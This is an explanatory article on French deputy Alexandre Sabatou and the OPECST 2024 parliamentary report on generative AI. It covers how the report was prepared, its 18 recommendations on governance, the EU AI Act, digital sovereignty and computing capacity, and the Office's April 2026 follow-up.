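# Alexandre Sabatou and the French parliament's 2024 report on generative AI

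## Who is Alexandre Sabatou, and how was the report written?

Alexandre Sabatou (born 18 February 1993) is a French politician in the Rassemblement National, Marine Le Pen's far-right party. He has represented the third constituency of the Oise, north of Paris, in the National Assembly since June 2022. In November 2024 he and two senators signed the French parliament's report on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) runs to some 380 pages. It covers how the technology works, how it may affect French politics, work and culture, and how governments regulate it, and makes 18 recommendations at the end.

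The two senators are Patrick Chaize, of the centre-right Républicains, and Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist. They and Sabatou wrote the report on behalf of OPECST (the Office), the joint body of deputies and senators that advises parliament on scientific and technological choices. Sabatou was one of its vice-presidents at the time.

### From state IT to the Assembly

On his Assemblée nationale page, Sabatou lists his profession as *chef de projets SI*, a manager of information-system projects, and his constituency address as Chambly, a small town in the south of the Oise. He gave the dates of his earlier jobs in a declaration of interests signed on 30 July 2024 for the HATVP, the authority that watches for conflicts of interest among French officials. He managed IT projects at the AIFE, the agency responsible for the state's financial software, from January 2017 to October 2021, and then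 at the customs administration from November 2021 until his election. Those five and a half years of computing work in the administration are useful background for an inquiry into AI, though the work was quite different from machine learning research.

Sabatou came to the Rassemblement National through smaller parties. In 2018 he took charge of the youth wing of Debout la France, a sovereigntist party, and in 2020 he left for L'Avenir français, a movement founded by other former members. In 2022 he won a seat that the Socialists had held for twenty years before Pascal Bois took it for President Macron's party in 2017. After Macron dissolved the Assembly in June 2024, Sabatou received 43.1 per cent of the first-round vote, about 13 points more than in 2022, and then kept the seat.

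He has held one other parliamentary post, as a substitute member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) in Strasbourg. PACE's *Mr Alexandre SABATOU (France, ECPA)* lists his term as 29 November 2024, the day after the Office adopted the AI report, to 25 January 2026. His work there included standing in for a party colleague, Pierre Meurin, on the migration committee.

### What the Office is

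Parliament created the Office by a law of 8 July 1983, which passed unanimously. According to the Assemblée nationale's September 2023 factsheet, *L'Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques*, members had found during debates on nuclear power, space and the national cable plan that they could not independently judge the government's technical decisions. The law tasks the Office with informing parliament about the consequences of such decisions. The Office has published more than 230 reports, on subjects from dam safety to vaccine hesitancy.

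Eighteen deputies and eighteen senators sit on the Parliamentary Office for Scientific and Technological Assessment (OPECST), in proportion to the size of the political groups in each chamber. The presidency alternates between the chambers every three years, and the first vice-president always comes from the other chamber. In November 2024 the president was Stéphane Piednoir, a senator, and the first vice-president was Pierre Henriet, a deputy. Sabatou was one of six other vice-presidents, three from each chamber. A council of 24 scientists advises the office.

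An inquiry usually begins when a parliamentary committee, or the bureau (governing body) of either chamber, refers a subject to the Office. The Office then picks rapporteurs from its members to lead the inquiry and write it up. They are usually a pair that mixes deputy and senator, woman and man, majority and opposition. The rapporteurs start with a feasibility study, which their colleagues debate, and then hold hearings and make visits. They have the same powers as the finance committees' special rapporteurs, so they can inspect any state body on site and demand its papers, apart from defence and security secrets. In 2011, two rapporteurs used these powers to make unannounced visits to nuclear power stations. At the end of an inquiry, the rapporteurs submit their conclusions and recommendations to the whole Office, which votes on whether to publish.

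Most of those votes are unanimous, and the Office works to make them so. Piednoir opened the meeting on the AI report by reminding members that the Office's work should reach the widest possible scientific consensus, and that party positions belonged in the committees and the two chambers (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 198*, 2024). The Office advises and does not legislate, so its reports are most useful when members who disagree about policy can all accept them as an account of the facts. Seeking that agreement leaves some sentences vague.

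### From the referral to the vote

The bureaus of both chambers referred the subject to the Office in July 2023, at the initiative of Yaël Braun-Pivet, president of the National Assembly, and Gérard Larcher, president of the Senate. Joint referrals are rare, and the two presidents meant this one, which marked the Office's fortieth anniversary, as a sign of support. They asked for a study of the "new developments" in AI, which the rapporteurs took to mean mainly those since the Office's first report on the subject, by Claude de Ganay and Dominique Gillot, in March 2017. The other predecessor is the 2018 report that the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani wrote for the government, which became the basis of France's first national AI strategy.

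On 26 October 2023 the Office appointed four rapporteurs instead of the usual two: Sabatou, Chaize, Narassiguin and Huguette Tiegna, a deputy from Macron's party. They were two deputies and two senators, two women and two men, and they represented four political tendencies. The deputy Patrick Hetzel was never a co-rapporteur, though some accounts name him as one.

The report's annex lists everyone the rapporteurs heard. It gives no total, but the entries add up to about 195 names, 62 from hearings and the rest from four trips abroad. The list includes Villani and de Ganay; Gilles Babinet, co-chair of the national digital council; Bruno Sportisse, head of the computing research institute Inria; the AI researchers Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia; and Laurent Alexandre, an entrepreneur and essayist. The rapporteurs also heard three people from Mistral AI, the best-known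 French developer of language models, and representatives of Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM in France. Siméon Campos represented SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk.

Full minutes exist for one hearing, held on 26 March 2024 (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). There, the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the government's commission on AI, defended their proposal to spend €5 billion of public money a year for five years. Sabatou asked how France could attract long-term private investment, and whether €25 billion would be enough to compete with companies the size of OpenAI. He also asked whether some matters, such as data handling, should remain purely French rather than European.

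All the trips fell between February and April 2024.

| Destination | Dates (2024) | Names listed | Among those the rapporteurs met |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21–23 February | 19 | AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| New York, Washington, San Francisco | 14–21 April | 78 | Four members of Congress, the White House science office, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta |
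| Brussels | 24–25 April | 8 | An adviser to Commissioner Thierry Breton, the European Parliament's research service |
| Netherlands | 25–26 April | 28 | Europol, four ministries, Delft University of Technology |

These numbers make the inquiry look a little more impressive than it was. About a quarter of the names from the trips belong to French diplomats, attachés and the overseas staff of French research bodies. The list also leans towards companies and public institutions, and it unevenly represents the debate over AI's dangers. It includes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic of those dangers, but not Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientist who is worried about them.

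The rapporteurs' legal powers extend only to the French state, so abroad they relied on what their hosts chose to tell them. Narassiguin recalled asking Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, about the electricity its processors consume, and getting no precise answer. In San Francisco they met EveryoneAI, a mostly French group that studies the effects of AI on small children. Sabatou recounted the group's example of children who had "swum with whales" in virtual reality and later remembered it as real. They also met French engineers who had left for California. In the Netherlands, Sabatou admired an arrangement that lets researchers spend three to five years in a company, on better pay, and then return to their university.

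Tiegna lost her seat in July 2024, after the dissolution. Only sitting members may present or sign a report of the Office, so her name is not on the cover. Piednoir thanked her at the meeting. Her departure left two senators and one deputy, upsetting the balance between the chambers. She was still a rapporteur throughout the period of the trips, so the three names on the cover don't include everyone who took part.

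The Office met for about two hours on the morning of 28 November 2024. According to the OPECST minutes, ten of its 36 members were present, seven senators and three deputies, and three of the ten were the rapporteurs. Daniel Salmon, an Ecologist senator, objected to the first recommendation, which was to give up an approach to AI "exclusively" concerned with risks. He feared that readers would see this as hiding the risks. Piednoir replied that the risks were real, that the rapporteurs wanted to present the benefits alongside them, and that he found the text balanced. Salmon still voted for the report, and the Office adopted it unanimously.

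### Who presented what, and who wrote it

The report has three parts, and each rapporteur presented one.

Chaize handled the part on the technology. It begins with the early history of AI, then describes the two main families of methods: symbolic AI, which applies logical rules, and connectionist AI, which finds statistical patterns in data. It then explains the Transformer, the 2017 design behind ChatGPT, and ends with the AI value chain, the ten or so steps from energy and silicon to the applications people use.

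Narassiguin covered the consequences of AI. She began with politics (dependence on American firms, disinformation, cyberattacks and the possibility of a machine beyond human control), then discussed health, growth, energy use and jobs, and finished with culture, copyright and scientific research.

Sabatou presented the section on governance, which covered France's national strategy since 2017 and its failings, a comparison with seventeen other countries, and about ten competing projects for governing AI worldwide. He then read out the recommendations, five of them aimed at the AI Action Summit that France was to host in Paris in February 2025.

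There is no evidence in the record that Sabatou wrote the third part or that the recommendations are his. The minutes show who spoke but not who drafted which chapter, and the report uses the collective "your rapporteurs" throughout. Much of what each rapporteur said at the meeting also follows the printed summary almost word for word. When Sabatou said that a good AI at home was better than a very good one at the neighbours', he was presenting the sixth recommendation, which Chaize and Narassiguin had also signed. The spoken version is occasionally sharper. For example, the report describes the French Tech, the state's programme for start-ups, as too elitist and "often" ill-suited to its purpose, but Sabatou left out "often" when he spoke.

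For the same reason, the report is a poor guide to what the Rassemblement National wants. A Socialist and a Républicain also signed the whole report, and where the signatories disagreed, the wording allows for both views. The sixth recommendation calls for an independent "French or European" AI industry, which accommodates an open disagreement between Sabatou and Narassiguin over which of the two should come first. The vote doesn't commit the other parties to every line of the text either. Salmon voted yes but protested, and most of the Office's members were not present.

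It is safest to credit the adopted text, including its recommendations, to the Office, and to treat a rapporteur's opening presentation as a paraphrase that should be checked against the printed report. Remarks a rapporteur made in the discussion afterwards, at a hearing or in public are that person's own views. Speakers often make this plain. Sabatou told the meeting that he favoured a sovereign fund for new technologies, financed by household savings, and no such fund appears among the 18 recommendations. Narassiguin used the word "personally" when she introduced her case for sovereignty at the European level.

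It is harder to tell whom Sabatou meant by "we". When Senator Anne-Catherine Loisier warned against regulating the technology too early, he answered that "we" shared her concern, because early rules handicap French companies. Moments before, Narassiguin had told Loisier that American firms were rather glad to have European rules, because they could cite those rules to reassure their customers.

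## What does the report recommend on regulation and governance, and what came of it?

The rapporteurs limited themselves to 18 recommendations so that they could publicise them more easily. Five are requests for the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, and the other 13 concern French policy. In summary, Sabatou and colleagues ask France to do the following.

For the Paris summit:

1. Have the participants recognise that AI raises many kinds of issue, and give up an approach based only on risk.
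2. Place the world governance of AI under a single organisation, the UN.
3. Begin a worldwide regulation that covers every stage of AI, drawing on the work of the OECD and the EU.
4. Announce a European cooperation programme that includes at least France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain.
5. Give parliament a part in organising the summit.

For national policy:

6. Develop an autonomous French or European industry across the whole AI value chain.
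7. Adopt an AI policy with objectives, resources and ways to monitor it.
8. Steer that policy from the highest level of government.
9. Teach pupils, students, workers and the general public about AI.
10. Support workers and society as AI spreads, mainly through continuing training.
11. Open a national dialogue on AI with employers and unions.
12. Mobilise the French AI sector, with regional centres.
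13. Renew Confiance.ai, a programme that helped industrial firms use trustworthy AI, or set up an equivalent.
14. Support public research across disciplines and across different AI techniques.
15. Take a larger part in setting technical standards.
16. Keep sovereign control of data from French culture, and build datasets on French-speaking cultures.
17. Prepare a reform of intellectual property, including copyright.
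18. Give the Office the job of monitoring and evaluating the government's AI policy.

Most of the recommendations are about training, research and organisation. Only a handful would change the rules for companies that make or use AI. The rapporteurs also say little about money. They write that Confiance.ai cost the state about €3.75 million a year, and call this 1 per cent of the €37 billion they say the government's AI commission proposed. Both the percentage and the total are wrong. The commission proposed €27 billion over five years, as the rapporteurs write elsewhere, and the programme's share is less than a tenth of 1 per cent, so the mistake weakens their case that the programme was cheap.

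### What the Paris summit delivered

The Office voted ten weeks before the summit opened, which left little time to influence it. President Macron had named Anne Bouverot as his envoy in March 2024, and the organisers had already chosen five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, culture, trustworthy AI and global governance. The rapporteurs welcomed this range because the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul had concentrated on safety. They wanted the summit to add education and digital sovereignty to the themes and to make the broad approach official in a final declaration.

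The summit did produce a broad declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which covers access to AI, jobs, market concentration and energy use as well as safety. Some sixty countries signed it, but the United States and Britain declined. The Office probably deserves little credit for the declaration's scope, because the organisers had chosen that direction before the report came out. The organisers also kept their five themes and did not add education or sovereignty to the titles.

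The request for a single world organisation was less successful. The signatories acknowledged the separate work of the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20 and called for more coordination, which is close to the arrangement the rapporteurs had wanted to end.

The main announcement on European cooperation was InvestAI, the European Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI across the whole Union. But the rapporteurs, including Sabatou, a Rassemblement National deputy, had in mind a smaller group of countries with a shared approach to ethics and the long-term effects of AI, which would help avoid "only capitalist, security-driven and oppressive uses" of it.

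The last summit request was for one deputy and one senator to sit on the steering committee. Sabatou and Narassiguin reported to the Office about AI again in April 2026, and according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026), neither mentioned the summit or what happened to the five requests.

### One world body in place of ten projects

The most ambitious of the 18 proposals is to put the global governance of AI under the UN. In their summary, Sabatou and colleagues count about ten projects for governing AI worldwide, including those of the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G20, the G7, the World Economic Forum, the BRICS countries and China. They consider having so many projects inefficient and want a single international regulation, overseen by the UN because they see it as the only organisation with full legitimacy among states.

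The rapporteurs go further on this in the full report than in the summary. They want a new specialised institution within the UN system, rather than extra duties for an existing agency. Its work would range from coordinating regulation to narrowing the digital divide between rich and poor countries. They draw the content of the rules from the OECD, which divides an AI system into its context, its input data, the model, and the tasks and outputs. Regulators would have to consider each of these, from design and training to final use.

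Merging the ten projects would be harder than their number suggests, because they do different jobs. The OECD publishes principles and measurements, while the Council of Europe has a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The rapporteurs list ten signatories, including the United States, Britain and the EU, but also report the criticism that the treaty's duties on private companies are optional in practice, because states can either apply the treaty to companies or take "other measures" of their own. Critics, including the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, blame pressure from the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Since a few dozen governments could agree only on these terms, a binding text for the whole UN seems unlikely soon.

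Piednoir asked at the November 2024 meeting whether the idea was realistic and how long it would take. Chaize replied that the rapporteurs hoped to use the Paris summit to advance it. Narassiguin supported further talks at the UN but expected no binding framework in the short term, because the interests of China and the United States conflict.

So far she has been right. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of forty experts, which assesses evidence, and a regular dialogue between governments. Member states had agreed on both the year before. Neither can bind a state or a company, and neither is the specialised institution the Office asked for.

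### Two laws in one: the report on the AI Act

Some 17 pages of the report cover the AI Act, the binding EU regulation of 13 June 2024. The rapporteurs' main point is that it combines two different systems. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated the uses of AI according to their risk, not the technology itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then added rules for AI models.

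The first system has several tiers. The Act bans some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, recognising emotions at work and certain kinds of facial recognition. It puts the heaviest duties on high-risk uses, in fields such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. For limited-risk uses, companies mainly have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

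The second system applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The makers of all these models have some basic duties. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce risks at the European level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

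The Act presumes systemic risk when developers use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. The Commission can also designate a model on the basis of seven criteria, such as its size, its abilities and its number of users. The rapporteurs wrongly give the threshold as a number of operations per second. It is a total for the whole training run, which one can estimate with a formula that they reproduce:

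training calculations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The rapporteurs' example is Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens (the report has 15 billion, another error). The formula gives 7.2 × 10²³. The rapporteurs place the model "just below" the threshold, but this figure is only about one-fourteenth of it. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had both passed the threshold by 2023. An American executive order that year set a threshold ten times higher and attached only reporting duties to it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

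In the summary, the rapporteurs call the EU's rules complex and unfavourable to innovation. When Sabatou presented the rules to the Office, he said only that they "seem" so. The rapporteurs have good grounds for calling them complex. The two systems can overlap, so one product can fall under both. Four new bodies, most of them advisory, help to apply the Act, and the rapporteurs think the Commission could have managed alone. The timetable runs from 2024 to 2031, with new steps almost every year. The rapporteurs write that "usine à gaz", a French term for a needlessly complicated contraption, would be a euphemism.

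The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Gilles Babinet told the rapporteurs that regulating AI before anyone knows its economic effects tends to favour large American firms over young European ones. His co-chair at the national digital council, the economist Joëlle Tolédano, pointed out that compliance costs weigh more on a company with Mistral's revenue than on an American giant. But the computer scientists Laurence Devillers, Serge Abiteboul and Raja Chatila saw value in rules for AI companies, including rules for models. Patrick Bezombes, who represents France in European standards work, argued that strict standards create trust, which helps small firms too. The rapporteurs do not estimate compliance costs, so whether their verdict is convincing depends mostly on which witnesses one believes.

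Yoshua Bengio, whose hearing the report mentions but its annex omits, made a different objection. He expected models to become more capable while needing less computing power to train, so a threshold based on calculations would miss some powerful ones. His objection supports measuring models differently but doesn't support leaving them unregulated.

Some of the law has changed since the report. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, as planned. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses, so the report's later dates are no longer reliable. The rapporteurs also describe two draft directives that would help people harmed by AI get compensation. The EU had already adopted the one on defective products in October 2024. In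 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the other, on liability for fault.

### Sabatou's case for regulating uses

Sabatou gave his own views in a few remarks during the discussion on 28 November 2024, according to OPECST's minutes. He said France should regulate the uses and purposes of AI, not the technology itself. He told Loisier that early rules handicap French companies, which was also his reason for wanting to act through the UN; he said the EU was "not necessarily the best level". He gave deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video of people) as an example of a use that needs rules, and asked whether a watermark was enough and whether the law should penalise those who spread them.

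The preference for the UN makes some sense, because a worldwide rule would also bind American and Chinese competitors and so would not put French firms at a disadvantage. But the AI Act already covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, and even systems abroad if people use their output in the EU. Tolédano's point about small firms remains, but a worldwide regulation could burden them in the same way. Sabatou also did not say what to do while the UN negotiates.

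Sabatou's evidence that rules drive talent away is thin. He said that the French engineers the rapporteurs met in San Francisco had left for a less restrictive environment. Chaize, speaking of the French people they met in America, mentioned good pay and the freedom to work on exciting projects. Narassiguin attributed the departures to resources and the chance to work with the best people, and noted that Britain and the Netherlands lose researchers too. The AI Act can't have been the cause, because the visit took place in April 2024, before the Council gave the Act its final approval. Sabatou may have meant French or European rules in general, but he named none.

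The idea of regulating uses is stronger, and it isn't unique to Sabatou's party. The Commission's first draft was based on it, and the French and German governments defended it when they resisted the rules for models. The same model can draft a letter or forge a politician's voice, and a law on forgery will still make sense when the technology has changed. But a small company building on someone else's model often can't inspect or repair it, which is a good reason to place some duties on the model's maker. The report that Sabatou signed reflects this in its third recommendation, which calls for regulation that takes account of design, training and tuning as well as use.

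He also did not always object to acting early. When he told the story of the children and the whales, he called regulation "very important" because nobody knows the long-term effects. This view is compatible with regulating uses, but harder to reconcile with a general warning against early rules.

On deepfakes, the law of 21 May 2024 on digital safety had partly settled his question six months earlier. It made it an offence to publish an AI-generated likeness of someone without their consent, unless the fake is obvious or labelled. The penalty online is up to two years in prison and a fine of €45,000. The rapporteurs mention this law for its other provisions. It would have been more useful to ask whether the police and the courts can apply it.

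Narassiguin instead wanted to continue with European rules while international talks went on. She cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to argue that when Europe regulates a sector, companies adapt in order to enter its market, and good practice spreads. That fits the GDPR reasonably well. She added that even non-binding standards help, but the report's own evidence makes this doubtful. Apple and Meta refused to join the AI Pact, a set of voluntary commitments that the Commission proposed in 2024, and the rapporteurs regret that companies' self-regulation seldom leads to precise norms, let alone binding ones. Still, the two agreed on some points. Narassiguin also wanted flexible rules that would not hold back innovation, and she agreed that legislation often moves too slowly for AI.

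### Who should run AI policy in France

The rapporteurs' main complaint about French AI policy is that nobody is in charge of it. The national AI coordinator leads a very small team inside a department of the economics ministry and has no real authority over the strategy. The post was vacant for about four months in 2019–2020 and for six months in 2022. The rapporteurs want the coordinator to answer to the prime minister, with a mandate across all ministries. They welcomed the appointment of a junior minister for AI and digital affairs, but saw it as a symbolic first step.

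Their complaint about how the strategy was steered had support from the Cour des comptes, the state audit court, which reviewed the strategy in April 2023. It found that France ranked tenth of 47 countries for AI publications in 2021, but 44th after adjusting for the size of the economy. It also criticised weak coordination and scattered funding. These findings show that the complaint was shared outside the opposition, though they don't prove that a coordinator under the prime minister would do better.

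The Office asks for a copyright reform but does not fully specify what it should contain. The reform would have to balance the interests of the owners of works and the companies that train models on them, and settle who, if anyone, owns what an AI produces. One option the rapporteurs want to debate is *droits voisins*, rights related to copyright that already bring payments to the music, film and press industries. Another is to make companies remove the influence of illegally collected data from a finished model through machine unlearning, a technique they admit is still emerging. They refer to the 33 recommendations in a report by the Assembly's law committee for further options.

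The law committee had also proposed that the Office follow AI permanently, and this is the last of the 18 recommendations. The Office has begun to do so on its own initiative, holding a public hearing on 2 April 2026 on where AI is heading and how people use it.

### The seven recommendations of April 2026

Sabatou and Narassiguin presented the conclusions of that hearing on 30 April 2026. Narassiguin said that parts of the 2024 report were already obsolete and that the hearing was meant to complete it. The Office adopted seven recommendations:

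1. Support joint public and private research, and put companies that need AI in touch with start-ups.
2. Encourage a variety of basic research, since nobody can predict the next advance.
3. Encourage frugal and efficient AI.
4. Measure the climate impact of AI better, and favour uses that help the energy transition.
5. Train employees, pupils and students.
6. Get companies to act against "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by staff without their employer's knowledge.
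7. Ensure strict respect for French and European AI rules.

The vote that morning was unanimous, although members had just rejected a note on a pesticide after splitting six to six. The seven do not include the UN proposal or copyright reform.

Presenting the seventh recommendation, Narassiguin described the EU's rules as among the most advanced in the world and wanted the authorities to apply them rigorously and punish companies that break them. The tone is very different from that of 2024, but the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. One can find a law clumsy and still want companies to obey it, and the Office never asked for the AI Act's repeal. But the rules include those for general-purpose models, which drew most of the criticism in 2024 and fit least well with Sabatou's principle. As co-rapporteur, he endorsed their strict enforcement.

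He did not comment on the change. When the deputy Maxime Laisney objected that the recommendations left out the political choice of which technologies to allow, Sabatou replied that it is very hard to know in advance which solution to develop, and that use will guide the choice. He then said the 2024 report's position was that politicians should legislate on the consequences of AI, even if that means restricting its use. His example was again deepfakes, which by then had begun to target some of his colleagues.

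## How do the report and Sabatou propose to make France less dependent on foreign AI?

When Sabatou read out the 18 recommendations in November 2024, he called the sixth, for an autonomous French or European AI industry, the most important of those on national policy. The rapporteurs' aim was digital sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use and govern digital technology without depending on foreign firms or states.

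The rapporteurs start from the dominance of the United States. American companies lead in models and in the data centres that run them, and one of them, Nvidia, designs the processors that almost everyone uses. Sabatou and colleagues write that Taiwan, which is within reach of the Chinese military, makes two thirds of the world's chips and over 90 per cent of the most powerful ones. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and China wants the whole AI value chain within its borders by 2030. The rapporteurs fear that France, caught between the two, will become a "digital colony", by which they mean a country that buys expensive technology from dominant powers and is only a market to them. They take the phrase from the senator Catherine Morin-Desailly.

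They don't think this has happened yet, and call France an "intermediate power". Part of their evidence is an index by researchers linked to Tufts University, which gives the United States 90.7 points and China 68.5, and puts France just above the average, near Germany, Canada and Japan. But the index predates the spread of generative AI and depends heavily on how much data a country has. A McKinsey study from October 2024, which they also cite, is more useful because it examines each link in the value chain. European firms lead in only one, the machines that etch chips, thanks to the Dutch company ASML. They still compete in models, applications and services. In raw materials, chip design, chip manufacture, cloud computing and supercomputers, they have less than 5 per cent of the market.

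The sixth recommendation is therefore very ambitious, even though the rapporteurs say France need not try to rival America or China. They accept that it must keep buying part of the chain abroad for now, but want to develop the missing links over the medium and long term, "sheltered from the world market". They don't estimate the cost. The government's AI commission did estimate it for one link, and wanted €7.7 billion over five years for a European AI chip industry, the largest item in its €27 billion plan. The rapporteurs call for the whole chain, yet doubt that the state will find the €27 billion for this smaller programme.

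### What the rapporteurs would do differently

The rapporteurs criticised French AI strategy partly for its lack of continuity. President Hollande's government launched a plan in January 2017, and its successor dropped it within months. President Macron's 2018 strategy had €1.5 billion and aimed to make France a world leader. A second phase, for 2021 to 2025, was to receive another €2.2 billion. The Cour des comptes found that the first phase had mostly stopped France from falling further behind in the few fields it covered. In May 2024 Macron promised €400 million for nine centres of excellence. He also promised a fund, a quarter of it public money, for neglected areas such as chips and cloud computing. The rapporteurs welcomed the fund but worried that similar plans at the European level would delay it.

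The rapporteurs also want to abandon the "Start-up Nation", Macron's policy of encouraging fast-growing young companies, and its main instrument, the French Tech programme. Some of their witnesses thought it absurd to copy the idea from Israel, whose companies depend on the American market, when France is large enough to keep big companies at home. The entrepreneur Tariq Krim argued that the policy had favoured a few "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) whose main prospect was a sale to an American buyer, and neglected smaller firms in free software, cloud services and cybersecurity. The criticism is plausible, but the rapporteurs support it mostly with essays and press articles, and do not compare how the two kinds of company performed. Mistral AI, the company they most want to keep French, is a start-up that grew on private investment.

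The other sovereignty recommendations are cheaper. The Confiance.ai programme brought together universities and large firms in energy, defence, transport and manufacturing. Sabatou and colleagues call it inexpensive and effective and regret that it ended in 2024, though their summary gives no results showing that it worked. The programme cost €3.75 million a year, about one four-hundredth of what the AI commission wanted to spend annually on chips. Renewing it might help French manufacturers adopt AI, but would do little to reduce France's dependence on Nvidia.

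The rapporteurs want France to make more use of Afnor, its standards body, and Cofrac, which accredits testing laboratories. They object that European countries send employees of American and Chinese companies to represent them on standards committees. This is one of their more practical points, because standards turn general legal duties into tests that a product must pass, and sending different experts costs little.

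They describe sovereign control of French-language data as an "act of resistance" to American cultural dominance. They worry that models trained mainly on English text will spread American references and ways of thinking. Sabatou wanted to protect archives such as INA, the national broadcasting archive, and use them as reliable training data. For a protected archive to improve French models, developers also need permission to use it and a practical way to do so. The AI commission had proposed €35 million for a system to connect developers with the owners of cultural data.

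### How large is the computing gap?

The rapporteurs illustrate France's position by comparing Jean Zay, a public supercomputer for researchers, with Colossus, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis. Both use Nvidia's H100 chip. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, or 1,000 teraflops.

| | Jean Zay, after its 2024 extension | Colossus, autumn 2024 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 1,456 | 100,000 | 1 to 69 |
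| Stated performance | 125.9 petaflops | 3,400 petaflops | 1 to 27 |
| Implied performance per H100 | about 61 teraflops | 34 teraflops | |

The two ratios should be closer. Jean Zay's 2,248 older Nvidia chips, which add to its performance but not to its H100 count, explain only part of the difference. The machine reached 36.85 petaflops before the extension, so the 1,456 new chips seem to add about 61 teraflops each, while the same chip provides only 34 in Colossus.

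This is probably because the two totals use different performance ratings. Nvidia rates the H100 at 34 teraflops for ordinary high-precision arithmetic, and at 67 when the chip uses its special units for multiplying matrices. The Colossus figure fits the first rating, and the Jean Zay figure is close to the second. At 67 teraflops per chip, Colossus would reach 6,700 petaflops and the ratio would be about 1 to 53. Developers mostly train AI with faster, less precise arithmetic, so the number of chips is the better guide. The rapporteurs' performance figures make the gap look smaller than it was.

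In another way the comparison is unfair to France, since it sets one public research machine against the largest private one in the world. France is also due to host Alice Recoque, a much more powerful European supercomputer, though the rest of the EU will share it. And private French capacity has grown. Ecostylia's *$830 million, 13,800 Nvidia chips, 44 megawatts*, which relays a Reuters report of 30 March 2026, describes a data centre near Paris for which Mistral borrowed the $830 million. It is to have 13,800 chips, more than nine times the number of H100s in Jean Zay. In 2024 Colossus had seven times as many chips as the new data centre will have, and xAI already planned to double it. Progress on sovereignty is also limited, because the data centre will be run by a French company but still depend on Nvidia's chips.

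### France first or Europe first?

At the meeting of 28 November 2024, Sabatou said he disagreed with Narassiguin. He wanted to do as much as possible in France, for the sake of national sovereignty. He said France was not a small country; it had invented the TGV, its high-speed train, and had been among the first with good nuclear power stations. He argued that if France were starting on nuclear power in 2024, people would say it couldn't manage alone. He still wanted to work with Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain on some projects, and cited the success of Airbus.

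Narassiguin thought sovereignty over the whole value chain made more sense at the European level, with France as strong as possible within it. Because she thought the Americans were too far ahead in some areas, she wanted France to look for niches, as the Dutch had done after realising they couldn't compete with OpenAI or Nvidia. She suggested low-energy processors and data storage, and specialised models for fields such as health. She also rejected an "Airbus of AI", because the technology changes too quickly to rely on one champion.

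Sabatou's examples of trains and nuclear reactors are weaker than they sound. The state railway and the state electricity company bought them, so the makers had a guaranteed customer for decades. An AI company has to win many customers, who can switch to a better foreign model within weeks. France also built its main reactor fleet from an American design, under licence from Westinghouse, and gradually made the technology its own. The reactor history supports a patient industrial policy, but not the idea that France has to start without foreign technology.

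The evidence on market size favours Narassiguin. The AI commission report's two lead authors told the rapporteurs that France and its neighbours lack the large, uniform markets of America and China, which matters in an industry where big producers have a growing advantage. Smaller markets also make it harder to build large venture capital firms. In a policy playbook, Mistral AI likewise calls for the EU to align its markets and speed up procedures for talent, capital and compliance. But a European policy needs many governments to agree, and Sabatou could fairly reply that France can start sooner by itself. In practice, he and Narassiguin held similar positions. Both wanted to support Mistral, increase public support for French companies, and make it easier to move between universities and industry.

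### Mistral and the savings fund

Pierre Henriet, the Office's first vice-president, asked at the same meeting whether Mistral could meet the need for sovereignty. Narassiguin replied that Mistral had slipped in recent international rankings and that France should support it without depending on it. Sabatou agreed that it wasn't a leader. He called it the best choice for requests in French because a language carries a culture and a way of thinking, but he gave no test results to support this.

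His main worry was foreign ownership. OPECST records him saying that foreign investors were taking more of the company with each round of funding, and that it could end up in foreign hands. He cited Dailymotion, a French video site once popular in the French-speaking world, as a warning, saying it might still be an important company if it had been protected. But the French government did protect Dailymotion, by opposing a sale to Yahoo in 2013, and the site still lost to YouTube.

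Sabatou wanted his sovereign fund to address the shortage of capital by drawing on household savings, in the manner of the Livret A, a popular tax-free savings account whose deposits largely finance social housing. Marine Le Pen's 2022 presidential programme included a similar fund, which was to direct savings towards strategic sectors and innovation in general. Sabatou's proposal at least addresses the right problem, since a company that can't raise enough money in France will look for it abroad. But the state guarantees the Livret A, and savers can withdraw their money at any time, while investments in start-ups are risky and take years to pay off. Sabatou did not say how large the fund would be or who would bear its losses.

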